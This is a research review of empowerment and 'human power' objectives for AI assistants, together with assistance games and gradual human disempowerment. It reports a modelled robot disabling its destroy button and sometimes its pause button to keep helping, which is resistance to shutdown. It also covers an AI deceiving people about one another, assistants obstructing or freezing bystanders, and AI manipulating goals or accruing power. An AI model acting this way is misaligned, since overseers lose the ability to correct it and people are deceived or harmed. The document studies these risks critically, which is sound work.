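Ellis and colleagues trained three small language models on another AI model's attempted solutions to 4,138 competitive programming questions, without filtering out the wrong ones. In the evaluation, a larger model (Gemma-3-27B or Llama-3.3-70B) played the programmer. It accepted or rejected each suggestion from the assistant, then wrote up to ten tokens (short pieces of text) of its own. The table shows the percentage of 554 problems for which the finished program passed every test. The second of the three results columns is for assistants fine-tuned to write the next 20 tokens and stop.

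| Simulated programmer and assistant | Empowerment method | Fine-tuned on 20 tokens | Best of all the baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma with Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Gemma with Qwen3-8B | 17.8 | 8.6 | 10.1 |
| Gemma with Qwen3-14B | 17.0 | 8.8 | 10.1 |
| Llama with Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2 | 9.7 | 17.0 |
| Llama with Qwen3-8B | 21.8 | 16.7 | 19.8 |
| Llama with Qwen3-14B | 24.9 | 14.5 | 17.4 |

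The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 192 per cent over a fine-tuned baseline. That figure is hard to reconcile with the detailed results, where the largest gain over the 20-token baseline is 191 per cent and the average is about 107 per cent. That baseline was also weak. When Llama played the programmer, the assistants did better with no training than after learning to write 20 tokens. Compared with the best baseline in each row, the gain ranges from 10 to 151 per cent, and the smallest gain could be due to chance. The advantage still appears in all six rows, which is good evidence that stopping at unpredictable points helps a simulated programmer.

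The study of real programmers had 18 participants. Each worked on one of two Python problems. One was to simulate a player who walks on a grid with squares of lava. Participants spent 25 minutes on their problem without an assistant, then 15 minutes on it with each of two assistants. One assistant was trained with the empowerment method. The other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. The order of the assistants was random, and neither the participants nor the researcher knew which was which.

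| Measure | Empowerment method | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The 78 per cent corresponds to 14 of the 18 people. Ellis and colleagues give a p-value of 0.015, which matches a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.03. The empowerment assistant made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them at a 31 per cent higher rate, so they accepted fewer overall, about 17 each compared with 21. When asked which assistant's suggestions were more relevant, 61 per cent chose the empowerment assistant, a majority that is not statistically significant.

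These results are encouraging, but they don't show why people preferred the assistant. Its suggestions were about half as long, and people may like short suggestions. The simulations are more informative about this because they included baselines that wrote ten tokens or a random number of tokens, and those baselines solved fewer problems. However, the two experiments used very different thresholds. In the simulations with Gemma, an assistant learned to stop when the combined probability fell below 80 per cent. For the real programmers, the threshold was about 6 per cent, which people had preferred in a pilot study, so the assistant kept writing through much less predictable text.

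Ellis and colleagues also point out that a high acceptance rate isn't always good, because a suggestion can look right and still introduce a bug. Their study of real programmers measured preferences, acceptance and deletions, but not how many people solved the problem.

### Fetching a key and stepping aside

These assistants all used some form of empowerment, but Heitzig and Potham (2025) trained a robot to increase human power instead. In a small gridworld, a person wanted to reach a square behind a locked door but couldn't open it. The robot could fetch a key, but it didn't know which square the person wanted to reach, so every open square was a possible goal.

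The program first learned how the person would act for each candidate goal. It then trained the robot with a reward that depended on the person's power, changing the person's goal from time to time. Heitzig and Potham set ζ to 2 and both discount factors to 0.99. They also made the robot's choices partly random, to avoid pushing an imperfect measure to its extreme.

In all five training runs, each from a different random starting point, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

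The robot steps aside because this increases the person's power. Suppose the person can reach four squares on their side of the door and could reach four more beyond it if the way were clear. Ignoring delay, their power is 2 bits while the robot stands in the doorway and rises to 3 bits when it moves.

The experiment shows that a robot can learn several helpful steps in sequence from this reward alone. But it gives little reason to prefer human power to empowerment, because opening the door increases both, and Heitzig and Potham do not report training a robot on a different objective for comparison. Their more distinctive predictions, such as shorter menus and requests for confirmation, come from calculations on small models. The 2026 version of their work is theoretical, and they plan a companion paper to test the approach and develop a practical way to estimate the measure in larger worlds.

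### What happens to the bystander?

An assistant that helps one person may hinder someone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for other team members to meet.

Yang and colleagues studied this on five-by-five grids with walls, movable boxes, an assistant and two simulated people, a user and a bystander. Both people followed planned routes to their own goals and received a new goal whenever they reached one. The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's effective empowerment and others to help the user reach an inferred goal. Neither objective included the bystander.

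To measure the effect on the bystander, Yang and colleagues estimated at each step how much the bystander's next action would affect where they were three steps later. They added up these estimates over an episode of 50 steps, with later steps counting for less. They then compared the total with what it would have been alongside an assistant that acted at random:

disempowerment = total with the random assistant − total with the trained assistant.

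If the result is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. The table shows how often this happened in 100 randomly generated grids for each type of assistant.

| What the assistant could do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
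| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The bystander lost influence in 27 to 56 per cent of grids when the assistant maximised the user's empowerment, and in 49 to 96 per cent when it pursued the user's inferred goal. The difference was statistically significant only for the assistants that could move any box.

Yang and colleagues examined how the harm came about in the worst cases. One assistant, which could push boxes but not pull them, pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged the boxes to leave a narrow gap and stood in it. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

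Freezing the bystander was mainly a problem with assistants that pursued an inferred goal. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference. Assistants trained to empower the user had less to gain from freezing the bystander, because the program that calculated empowerment already assumed the bystander would move at random. If this explanation is right, the low figure of 27 per cent depends partly on this simplifying assumption, and a more realistic model of the bystander might give a different result.

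More capable assistants sometimes did less harm. Among those trained on empowerment, the rate of harm fell from 56 to 31 per cent when the assistant could move any box instead of only the ones beside it. Yang and colleagues think this gave it more ways to help the user without obstructing anyone.

The choice of a random assistant as the baseline affects these figures. In one grid, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant learned to leave the box there because moving it did nothing for the user. A random assistant would sometimes move the box by accident, so leaving it in place counts as disempowerment. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, the bystander would be no worse off. The percentages also count any fall in influence, however small, so they show how often bystanders lost influence but not how much.

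Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about when the harm occurs. Suppose that, compared with the random assistant, the trained assistant takes ten more actions that help the user and reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits each. Those actions take at least 2 bits from the bystander. If everything else the assistant does gives back at most 1.5 bits, the bystander loses at least 0.5 bits overall. The theorem does little more than add up gains and losses, but it explains why two assistants can have different effects in the same grid. The effect depends on how often an assistant takes harmful actions, as well as on whether they are available.

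Yang and colleagues tried to reduce the harm by training the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this in 110 grids where people also needed a key to reach their goals. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. Switching to the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 grids and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less.

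This assistant has to know what actions the bystander can take, which Yang and colleagues consider unrealistic when there are many bystanders. They also gave both people equal weight, but no weighting is obviously right, and any formula that combines several people's power has this problem. Their simulated bystanders never adapted to the assistant, but a real person might complain, take another route or get their own assistant.

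### Help that depends on the assistant

Apart from Yang and colleagues, these researchers trained assistants on some measure of ability but mostly judged them by results, such as goals reached, dishes prepared and programs that passed their tests. Judging by results is useful because an assistant trained to increase empowerment could score well on empowerment by connecting useless switches, which would not help anybody finish a program.

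However, results achieved with an assistant don't show how much the person can do. Suppose all four doors off the hallway are locked, and a robot opens whichever door the person approaches. The person reaches the room they want every time, as they would if the robot had given them a key instead. Both robots get the same score for success, but if they broke down, only the person with the key could still enter a room.

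Measuring human power while the robot is working would not reveal the difference either, because the person's capabilities are calculated on the assumption that the robot will keep helping. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume a small probability that it will start acting at random, or even trying to reduce people's power. That assumption would give the AI a reason to hand over the key.

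Preferences have a similar weakness, since people may enjoy using an assistant that leaves them less able to manage without it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studied real conversations with AI assistants, warns that optimising an assistant for short-term satisfaction may encourage behaviour that undermines people's long-term empowerment. Ellis and colleagues asked for opinions after 15 minutes with each assistant, too short to reveal such an effect.

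Yang and colleagues measured ability as an outcome, but only while the assistant was present and over the next three steps. In the study by Ellis and colleagues, the session without an assistant came first, so it could not show whether using one had changed what people were able to do. Giving participants a new problem to solve alone at the end would have tested this directly.

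## Is human power a safer objective for an AI than meeting people's goals?

An AI that raises human power doesn't try to work out what a person wants, so it can't misread their wishes, but that doesn't settle which design is safer. The AI can still do harm if its model of people's behaviour or its list of candidate goals is wrong. The objective also sometimes favours conduct that would worry most designers, such as disabling a button that would destroy the AI. Heitzig and Potham think their approach might be safer than rewarding an AI for reaching external goals, but they say it needs independent attempts to break it and tests with real people.

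### Learning a goal by helping

Researchers usually study the goal-meeting design as an assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues introduced in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a robot share a reward function *R*, but only the person knows one of its ingredients, θ (the Greek letter theta), which describes the goal. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person. Both try to maximise the same total:

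expected value of Σ γᵗ *R*(state, person's action, robot's action; θ).

Sharing the person's reward gives the robot a reason to pay attention to them. If it can't tell whether they want to be in A or B, it will often do better by waiting to see which door they approach than by guessing. *The Specification Trap* (2025) otherwise criticizes the framework, but credits it with producing systems that defer to human correction.

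Solving such a game exactly is usually impractical because the robot has to plan for everything it might come to believe as well as everything that might happen. Researchers have made progress on narrower versions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly, and gives efficient algorithms for both. It compares the reward they earn with a fixed fraction of what the best pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned.

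### A robot that the person cannot correct

A robot that infers a person's goal can start out so confident in its guess that nothing the person does will change it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example with building blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the robot will each add one more. The person wants one of two shapes. The first requires the person to place their block at the side. The second requires one block at the side and one on top, added in either order.

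The robot assumes that the person acts as if they were working alone. Somebody who wants the first shape will then always choose the side, and somebody who wants the second will choose it half the time. If *b* is the robot's initial belief in the first shape, its belief after seeing a block at the side is

*b* / (*b* + ½ × (1 − *b*)) = 2*b* / (1 + *b*).

With *b* at 0.3, this comes to 0.46. The robot still thinks the second shape is more likely, so it puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. Starting on top would not help the person either, because the robot would then add a block at the side. If the robot initially gives the second shape a probability above two-thirds, a person who wants the first cannot get it.

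The remedy is for the robot to assume that people choose their moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the second shape would then start on top, because a block at the side is ambiguous. The robot can therefore take a block at the side as a sign that the person wants the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this kind of reasoning resolves the ambiguity in one step in a class of games where the players can match actions to goals unambiguously. If the two shapes are the only candidate goals, the person has 0 bits of human power with the overconfident robot and 1 bit with the robot that reasons this way, so inferring goals well can give people power.

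The better robot relies on the assumption that people think about what it will conclude from their actions. A person who wants the second shape but hasn't thought about this may start at the side and end up with the first. Other researchers have questioned this approach for a similar reason. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot is still more responsive to what people do, even if its model of them is inaccurate.

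### Goals that change

A robot can identify a person's current goal correctly and still fail later. It infers goals from how people behaved in the world as it was, and *The Specification Trap* points out that these inferences may stop applying once the AI changes that world. For example, a robot that has watched someone go to room A every morning may conclude that they like room A. If they were going there for the only kettle, and the robot has just moved it to room B, that conclusion no longer helps the robot predict where they will want to go.

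*The Specification Trap* also uses an idea from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to raise a deeper doubt. If some of a person's values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them, then the θ the robot is trying to learn does not exist. Assistance games allow for uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but they assume the person has one.

The AI may change people's goals. In the standard game, the person's goal θ is fixed, so the robot gains nothing by persuasion. But a designer who wanted to allow for changes of mind might reward the robot for meeting whatever goal the person holds at the time. The robot could then get the maximum reward by locking someone in A and persuading them to like it.

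Human power is less vulnerable to this trick because a candidate goal counts whether or not anyone holds it. The prisoner in A scores 0 bits no matter how much they come to like A. But the AI needs to model how people would act for every goal on the list, which is harder than predicting how they will act for one. It also needs a rule for deciding whose power to raise, and when.

### Adding up people's power

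Heitzig and Potham combine the power of everyone the AI affects into a single number, present aggregate power:

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*), where the sum runs over all people.

*I* is each person's human power in bits, and ξ (xi, which does not denote a trajectory here) sets how strongly the AI should avoid inequality. A person with little power adds a large term to the sum, which lowers *P*. A very powerful person adds almost nothing, so making them more powerful barely changes *P*. The table gives *P* for two people when ξ is 1.

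| First person | Second person | Sum | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 2 bits | 0.25 + 0.25 | 1 bit |
| 1 bit | 3 bits | 0.5 + 0.125 | 0.68 bits |
| 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 + 0.5 | 0 bits |
| 0 bits | 10 bits | 1 + 0.001 | −0.001 bits |

The last two rows show how the formula protects a person's last bit of choice. Two people start with two options each. If the AI takes away all choice from one of them, that person's term rises to 1, which was the sum of both terms before the change. The other person's term stays above 0 however much they gain, so the new sum is greater than 1 and *P* falls.

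The formula comes from axioms, many of them familiar from welfare economics. The Pigou–Dalton principle requires that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total, as long as the transfer doesn't reverse their positions. A less common axiom requires that adding an all-powerful person to the population leave *P* unchanged, which keeps the AI focused on people who lack power.

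The value of ξ determines how many other people's gains a person is protected against. Heitzig and Potham prove that when everyone has 1 bit, gains to *k* other people cannot make up for one person's loss of their only bit if *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. In 2025, they set ξ to 1, which protects a person against gains to one other person but not to two. If the AI could raise two people from two options (1 bit) to more than four each by locking a third person in a room, *P* would go up. Protecting one person against gains to eight billion others would require a ξ of about 33.

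The guarantee also covers only the loss of a whole bit. With ξ at 1, if the AI leaves someone with 0.1 bits, meaning they are certain of one goal and have a 27 per cent chance of a second, it can make up for this by raising one other person from two options to 15. Among people with many options, the trades are much less extreme. If two people have 20 options each, two extra options for one outweigh the loss of one option for the other. If the person gaining options already had 40, they would need five more to outweigh the same loss.

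Every person adds a positive term to the sum, so each additional person lowers *P*, however well off they are. One person with 1 bit of power gives a *P* of 1 bit, and two such people give a *P* of 0. In Heitzig and Potham's model the population is fixed, and someone who died would presumably stay in the sum with no power, so the AI would have no reason to kill anyone, though it could have a reason to prevent births. Heitzig and Potham expect questions of population ethics, including who counts as human, to arise when an AI works on a very large scale.

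### Power later, and power with luck

The AI also has to compare power now with power later, and certain power with a gamble. Long-term power does both:

*L* = −log₂ of the expected value of [Σ γᵣᵘ × 2^(−η*P*ᵤ)]^ρ.

Here *P*ᵤ is aggregate power *u* steps from now, and γᵣ is the AI's own discount factor. The parameter η makes the AI prefer steady power to power that swings between high and low, while ρ makes it avoid uncertainty. For one person, with all the parameters except discounting set to 1, two bits today and two tomorrow give a sum of 0.5, while none today and four tomorrow give 1.06, which is worse because lower sums are better. Over a single step, a coin toss between 0 and 4 bits is worth as much as a guaranteed 0.91 bits, although it averages 2.

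The sum over time has the same peculiarity as the sum over people. A longer future adds more positive terms and so scores lower, even if people have just as much power at every step. This doesn't matter if every possible future in the model has the same length. If the AI could end the process early, the designer would need some other way to stop it from doing so.

### Why not choose the best action every time?

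Heitzig and Potham want the AI to maximise *L* only softly. The AI estimates the long-term power *Q* that would follow each action, and chooses each action with probability proportional to 2^(βᵣ*Q*). In their gridworld experiment βᵣ is 5, so an action that is 1 bit better than another is 32 times as likely, and one that is a tenth of a bit better is only 1.4 times as likely.

They give two reasons for not fully maximising the measure. First, the AI's model of the world will contain errors, and an AI that always takes the action with the highest estimated value will tend to pick actions whose value the model overestimates. Second, the measure will "almost certainly" leave out some aspects of power that matter, and full maximisation might drive those to terrible levels. In 2025 they added that some randomness lets the AI explore and so improve its model.

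Under soft maximisation, the AI will sometimes take a bad action, because it doesn't always choose the one that scores highest. Suppose that at every step the AI can do something sensible or something irreversible that reduces a person's power by 1 bit. With βᵣ at 5, it does the irreversible thing 3 per cent of the time. Over 20 steps, the chance that it does so at least once is 46 per cent. A higher βᵣ would make this less likely, but the AI would then rely more heavily on the measure. Soft maximisation therefore helps most when good actions score much higher than bad ones on the measure and the AI doesn't face the same dangerous choice repeatedly.

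### Shorter menus and labelled buttons

Heitzig and Potham work out what such an AI would do in several small models. One is the menu described earlier, where a person with a rationality β of 2 did best with about six options. With ζ still at 2, the formula gives a best number of 19 options at β = 3 and 54 at β = 4.

These menus are still long enough to cause many mistakes. With 19 options, the person picks the one they want 53 per cent of the time. As people become more rational, the AI lengthens the menu, and their success rate approaches (ζ − 1)/ζ, which is a half when ζ is 2. A designer who wanted a 90 per cent success rate would need a ζ of about 10. An AI built to meet goals would presumably offer fewer options, at the risk of leaving out the right one.

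Another model concerns commitments. Suppose a robot has two unlabelled buttons. One makes it open room A and the other room B, and the person can press only one. A person who has to guess reaches the room they want half the time, so if A and B are the only candidate goals, their power is −1 bit at ζ = 2. If the robot labels the buttons and binds itself to follow the labels, their power rises to 1 bit. This is why Heitzig and Potham's AI makes binding commitments. They prove the result for one perfectly rational person who thinks the robot might do anything it has not ruled out.

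When there are more goals than buttons, the robot has to group them. Heitzig and Potham suggest a procedure modelled on *k*-means clustering, a standard way of sorting data into groups:

1. Choose one goal at random for each button.
2. For each button, find the robot policy that best serves the goals in its group.
3. Move each goal to the button whose policy serves it best, then repeat from step 2 until the groups settle.

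Commands can work like buttons. A person reveals their goal by giving an order, so the AI can serve it without having predicted it. This answers the worry that an AI with no beliefs about people's goals would be useless to them. But the AI has to explain its commitments, and Heitzig and Potham note that nobody could take in every detail of a complicated policy.

### The pause button and the destroy button

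Many researchers want an AI to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. Heitzig and Potham model a robot that can enable or disable two buttons. One pauses the robot, which the person can later undo, and the other destroys it. A working pause button gives the person 1 extra bit of power, because a paused robot and a running robot are both possible goals. Two working buttons give 2 extra bits. But the person loses the robot's help while it is paused or destroyed.

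They conclude that in most cases the robot will enable the pause button and disable the destroy button. Destruction would end the robot's help for good, so the robot leaves that button working only if it estimates that people are very unlikely to press it. The robot will also disable the pause button if it expects people to use it too often or judges its own help too valuable to lose. In their numerical example, the person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot keeps the pause button working as long as it expects to be paused for less than about one step in 11.

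The appendix raises the number of bits to a negative power, which seems to be a slip, because the formula for *L* raises 2 to minus a multiple of the number of bits. Under the formula, with ξ and η set to 1, the pause button's extra bit halves the term for each step, but losing 10 bits of help multiplies the term by 1,024. The robot would keep the button only if it expected the person to use it in fewer than about one step in 1,000. For a robot that adds 3 bits, the limit is about one step in seven.

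By either calculation, the more useful the robot thinks it is, the less willing it is to let people pause it. A robot that overestimates its usefulness may therefore disable the button when people most need it. The model also assumes that people pause the robot with a fixed probability, so the robot learns nothing from an attempt to stop it. In an assistance game, someone reaching for the switch is evidence about θ and could persuade the robot that it is doing the wrong thing. On this point the goal-meeting design looks safer, provided that the robot's prior beliefs allow it to be persuaded.

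The proofs about commitments and buttons assume that the robot always takes the best action. A robot that maximised softly would usually do the same, but sometimes do the opposite.

### Predictions without proofs

Heitzig and Potham also expect some behaviour that they have not analysed formally. They think the AI would follow social norms that help people reach their goals, because people plan assuming that others will follow those norms. It would usually divide resources equally. It would give someone the means to harm themselves only if it thought they were very unlikely to do so, and would be even more reluctant to give them the means to harm others.

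One of Heitzig and Potham's less welcome predictions is that the AI might gain power for itself without aiming to. For example, it might do research and share all its findings, but people might understand only some of them. Human power would rise, but the AI's would rise faster. Heitzig and Potham find it debatable whether this would be a problem if people were also gaining power, but it would be one if the AI later malfunctioned or someone else took control of it. Their formula for *P* does not include the AI's own power, so a wider gap does not directly lower the score.

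The other prediction is that the AI might mislead people about one another. Suppose two people share a supply of fuel, and each would take too much if they knew the other would never retaliate. The AI could keep both from wasting the fuel by falsely convincing each that the other would retaliate, and both would be able to do more later. The AI calculates capabilities from what it thinks would really happen, so false beliefs raise the score not by themselves but by leading people to act in ways that leave everyone with more options. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty that grows with the difference between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the AI believes.

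They also remark that such effects would occur only when they increased aggregate human power, so the effects are not clearly undesirable. This defence is weak, since they recommend soft maximisation because the measure probably misses something. It could well miss people's ability to rely on what they hear about others.

### Would power serve whatever people want?

Jacob Cannell made a broader case for empowering people in an online post that provoked a long dispute. The argument starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that things like health, money and knowledge help with almost any long-term goal. If so, an AI that secured these for people would serve their goals without having to learn what those goals are. People's goals also change, so errors in a learned model of them grow over time. Cannell concedes that power is a poor guide to short-term pleasures, and says the AI should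 learn about those separately.

*Reaction to "Empowerment is (almost) All We Need"* traces the objections to the difficulty of defining power, and some of them do depend on the definition. If a machine encrypts whatever a person types and uses the result to choose one of 1,000 futures, the person's empowerment is about 10 bits because, as with the prisoner's 100 keys, it doesn't depend on whether the person knows which input leads where. Heitzig and Potham's measure, human power, is about −10 bits at ζ = 2 if only these futures count as goals, so this objection applies to it much less.

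Other objections apply to both measures. An AI whose objective is human power may stop people from using that power. For example, it may stop someone from buying an expensive dinner because they would have less money afterwards. In the *Lunar Lander* experiments by Du and colleagues, an assistant that gave too much weight to empowerment kept the craft hovering, because landing would have left the player with fewer options. Cannell replied that the game was too short, and that landing safely would be the empowering choice if the craft had limited fuel and the pilot had years of life ahead. That is true of the craft, but looking further ahead makes the dinner problem worse, because the money could always pay for something later.

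Critics also worried that an AI might make people more power-hungry. It could help someone by earning money for them, or it could make them so greedy that they might earn just as much themselves, and a measure of their later power might not distinguish the two. Cannell answered that an AI far more capable than people would find it more effective to earn the money itself. This makes the manipulation less likely, but doesn't give the AI any reason to consider it wrong.

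Heitzig and Potham's model partly removes the AI's incentive to change what people want. However the AI has treated people, it averages over all the candidate goals, so it calculates no gain from changing theirs. But their sketch of human behaviour also includes habits, which can depend on what has happened to a person. An AI that cared about people's later power could gain by teaching someone to hesitate before every choice they can't undo.

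Cannell's critics had a more basic objection, that power is valuable because of what people do with it. A measure of ability would score two futures equally if people had the same options in both. Yet in one future they might use those options for friendship, music and play, while in the other they might have stopped caring about anything except keeping their options open. Cannell argued that curiosity, status and fun evolved because they help people gain power, so an AI that empowered people would mostly preserve them. But people want fun for its own sake, regardless of why it evolved. An AI that valued fun only as a means to power would have no reason to preserve it after finding a more efficient means.

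People also sometimes give up power on purpose. A protester ties herself to a tree, and a tourist boards a submarine and cannot get out for hours. Some terminally ill people seek an assisted death, which several countries allow. Cannell thought any well-aligned AI would prevent suicide, so he counted this last case in favour of empowerment. His critics thought it showed that an AI needs some regard for what people actually want. They seem right about the general point, because hardly anyone would want an AI to stop the protester or the tourist.

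### Goals that are easy to serve

Anyone who can change the list of candidate goals can change the score without changing anybody's life. Suppose the list contains the four rooms off the hallway, and a person can reach all of them, which gives a score of 2 bits. Ignoring discounting, locking the person in room A lowers the score by the full 2 bits. Now add 12 goals, each to have the lamp in a particular colour, and suppose the lamp works from anywhere. The person can attain all 16 goals and scores 4 bits. If the AI locks them in A, they can still attain 13 goals and score 3.70 bits, so losing three rooms now lowers the score by only 0.30 bits. With 1,000 colours, the same loss lowers it by 0.004 bits.

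The axioms do not prevent this. Adding a trivial goal that everybody can reach raises human power and makes every serious loss look smaller. The AI need not intend to deceive anyone. The wishful thinking that Heitzig and Potham warn about can enter through the choice of goals as well as through the model of behaviour. If developers trained all the parts together and kept whichever version calculated the most human power, they would be selecting for long lists of trivial goals, such as lamp colours, and for models that overestimate human competence.

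A sensible precaution would be to draw up the list separately, fix it before calculating any scores, and check whether reasonable changes to it alter the AI's decisions. An assistance game has a similar weakness, because the designer chooses which values of θ the robot considers, but the robot must also fit its beliefs to what the person does. If someone keeps trying to leave the room and never touches the lamp, a robot that learns goals will soon stop thinking that they care about the lamp's colour, while an AI that never updates its list will keep treating the colour as something they care about.

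### Between the two designs

Heitzig and Potham propose a compromise that uses this evidence. The AI would start with no idea what people want and form beliefs by watching them, as in an assistance game. It would weight each possible goal by its current probability instead of counting all goals equally. A designer could choose any point between a purely empowering agent and a pure assistant by adjusting how fast the AI learns and forgets.

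Suppose a robot has time to unlock either room A or the other three rooms. If it weights the rooms equally, it unlocks the three. Once it thinks the probability that the person wants A is above one half, it unlocks A instead. If it is right, the person can enter the room they want, which a purely empowering robot would have left locked. If it is wrong, they can enter only a room they don't want. Forgetting old evidence limits the damage, because the weights drift back towards equality. Using unequal weights also means the designer has to give up the axiom that no goal matters more than another.

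Another compromise keeps the two aims separate. The AI would help its user, for example through an assistance game, but could take only actions that kept expected long-term power at least as high as it would be if aggregate power stayed at its present level. An AI that was sure a person wanted to stay in A forever could bring them everything they asked for but could not lock them in. If the AI had misread the goal, its help would be wasted, but the person would still have their other options.

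Heitzig and Potham warn that a constraint of this kind may sometimes leave the AI with no permissible action. It would also hinder people who want to do something irreversible. If the person in the hallway asked the AI to open a door that would lock behind them, the AI might have to refuse, even if no one else were affected. To let it agree, the designer would have to decide how much power people may give up on purpose and how the AI should tell a considered decision from a mistake.

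## Can people lose power while their goals are still being met, and could anyone measure it?

People can lose power while still getting what they want, at least in principle. Suppose a town can afford one new building a year, and its residents might want a clinic, a library, a pool or a school. At first they decide through votes and protests, and they get the building they want nine times out of ten. If we treat the residents as one person with four candidate goals and ignore discounting, their human power at ζ = 2 is log₂(4 × 0.81), about 1.70 bits. The town then hands the decision to an AI system that only builds clinics. As long as the residents want clinics, their success rate rises from 90 to 100 per cent, but their power falls to 0 bits.

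Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could cause a loss of this kind for humanity as a whole, even if no AI system plots against anyone. In their scenario, companies, governments and individuals adopt AI because it is useful to them, and people's influence over the economy, the state and culture shrinks as a result.

### Why institutions serve people now

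Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why large institutions broadly serve human interests today. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy, and the institutions need human labour and thought to function. The researchers consider this dependence easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

People can reliably buy coffee because they have money, and most have money because they can do useful work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI did most of the work more cheaply, wages would stop being the main way money reaches people, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

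Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a totalitarian state has to staff its security forces with people who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes from AI companies to today's rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. If AI also ran the police and the army, a revolt would be less of a threat to the state.

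Culture has depended on people in a similar way. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which limits the harm it can do. That limit would weaken if AI systems could create ideas and pass them to one another.

Competition makes this hard to resist. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defence may fall behind its rivals. Remedies can also create new dependence. If a state taxed AI profits to pay everyone an income, it could prevent poverty, but people would rely on the state for that income even though it no longer needed them.

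### Prosperity before loss

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people remain rich or become richer but control a shrinking share of what happens. Crime and petty corruption might fall, and public services might improve. Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and explain existing ones. As a partial precedent, they describe Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more productive than ever thanks to modern tools but have little influence within the states around them.

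In the absolute case, people struggle to meet basic needs in an apparently wealthy economy. For example, AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy while entertainment becomes almost free.

Incomes, crime rates and satisfaction surveys could therefore all improve during the relative stage and show a problem only when the absolute stage began. By then, strikes would have little effect on an economy that did not need workers, and protests would have little effect on a state that could predict and prevent them. Even then, the problem might not show if people's wants had adapted to what was available.

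The first stage need not lead to the second. Kulveit and colleagues would still count it as an enormous loss if people stayed comfortable but could no longer direct resources towards goals they chose themselves.

### Would people let it happen?

New technology has usually made people better off, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that it did so while economies still needed people, and that AI might end this need. They also argue that people could not count on noticing and stopping their loss of power, because the defences against it would weaken together. Companies that gained from replacing workers could use the profits to influence both public opinion and the laws meant to restrain them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owning capital would protect people for long, citing Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocrats started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still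 lost power to entrepreneurs.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this picture too close to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adjusts. Jedlička objects that the scenario has feedback loops that make matters worse but none that slow the process down. Yet people organise, and their reactions depend on how they interpret events as well as on the events themselves. If enough customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, people who believed AI was about to make them powerless might revolt long before it did.

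This is a good reason not to treat the scenario as a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues describe pressures that could overcome resistance, but they don't estimate how strong those pressures are. They do discuss regulation, taxes on AI and new democratic procedures, and explain why each might fail, so the charge that they ignore resistance goes too far. Jedlička's alternative is not comforting either, since it is that fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict, which might do more damage than the technology.

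The two accounts also differ over what people would notice. People revolt only if they believe they are losing something, and when services are improving they have little reason to believe it. A credible measure of lost influence could give them one. Jedlička discusses a related idea from economics called performativity, in which a description helps bring about what it describes. A published index of human influence might do the opposite, by provoking people to prevent the decline it predicted.

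### Which kinds of loss would be bad?

"Disempowerment" covers several different losses, and a measure of one may not detect another. Bales distinguishes three:

- Domination means that someone else has illegitimate power over a person, whether or not they use it.
- Incapacitation is losing the capacity to build a good life, which includes getting food and shelter and forming relationships.
- Disenfranchisement happens when humans no longer influence the overall direction of civilisation.

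Bales developed these terms to analyse AI systems that seize power, but they also fit the gradual scenario well. Relative disempowerment is disenfranchisement without incapacitation, and absolute disempowerment involves both. Bales himself mentions only in passing that AI might make the world too complex for people to understand or shape, and he sets aside the possibility that many AI systems with modest goals could together disenfranchise people.

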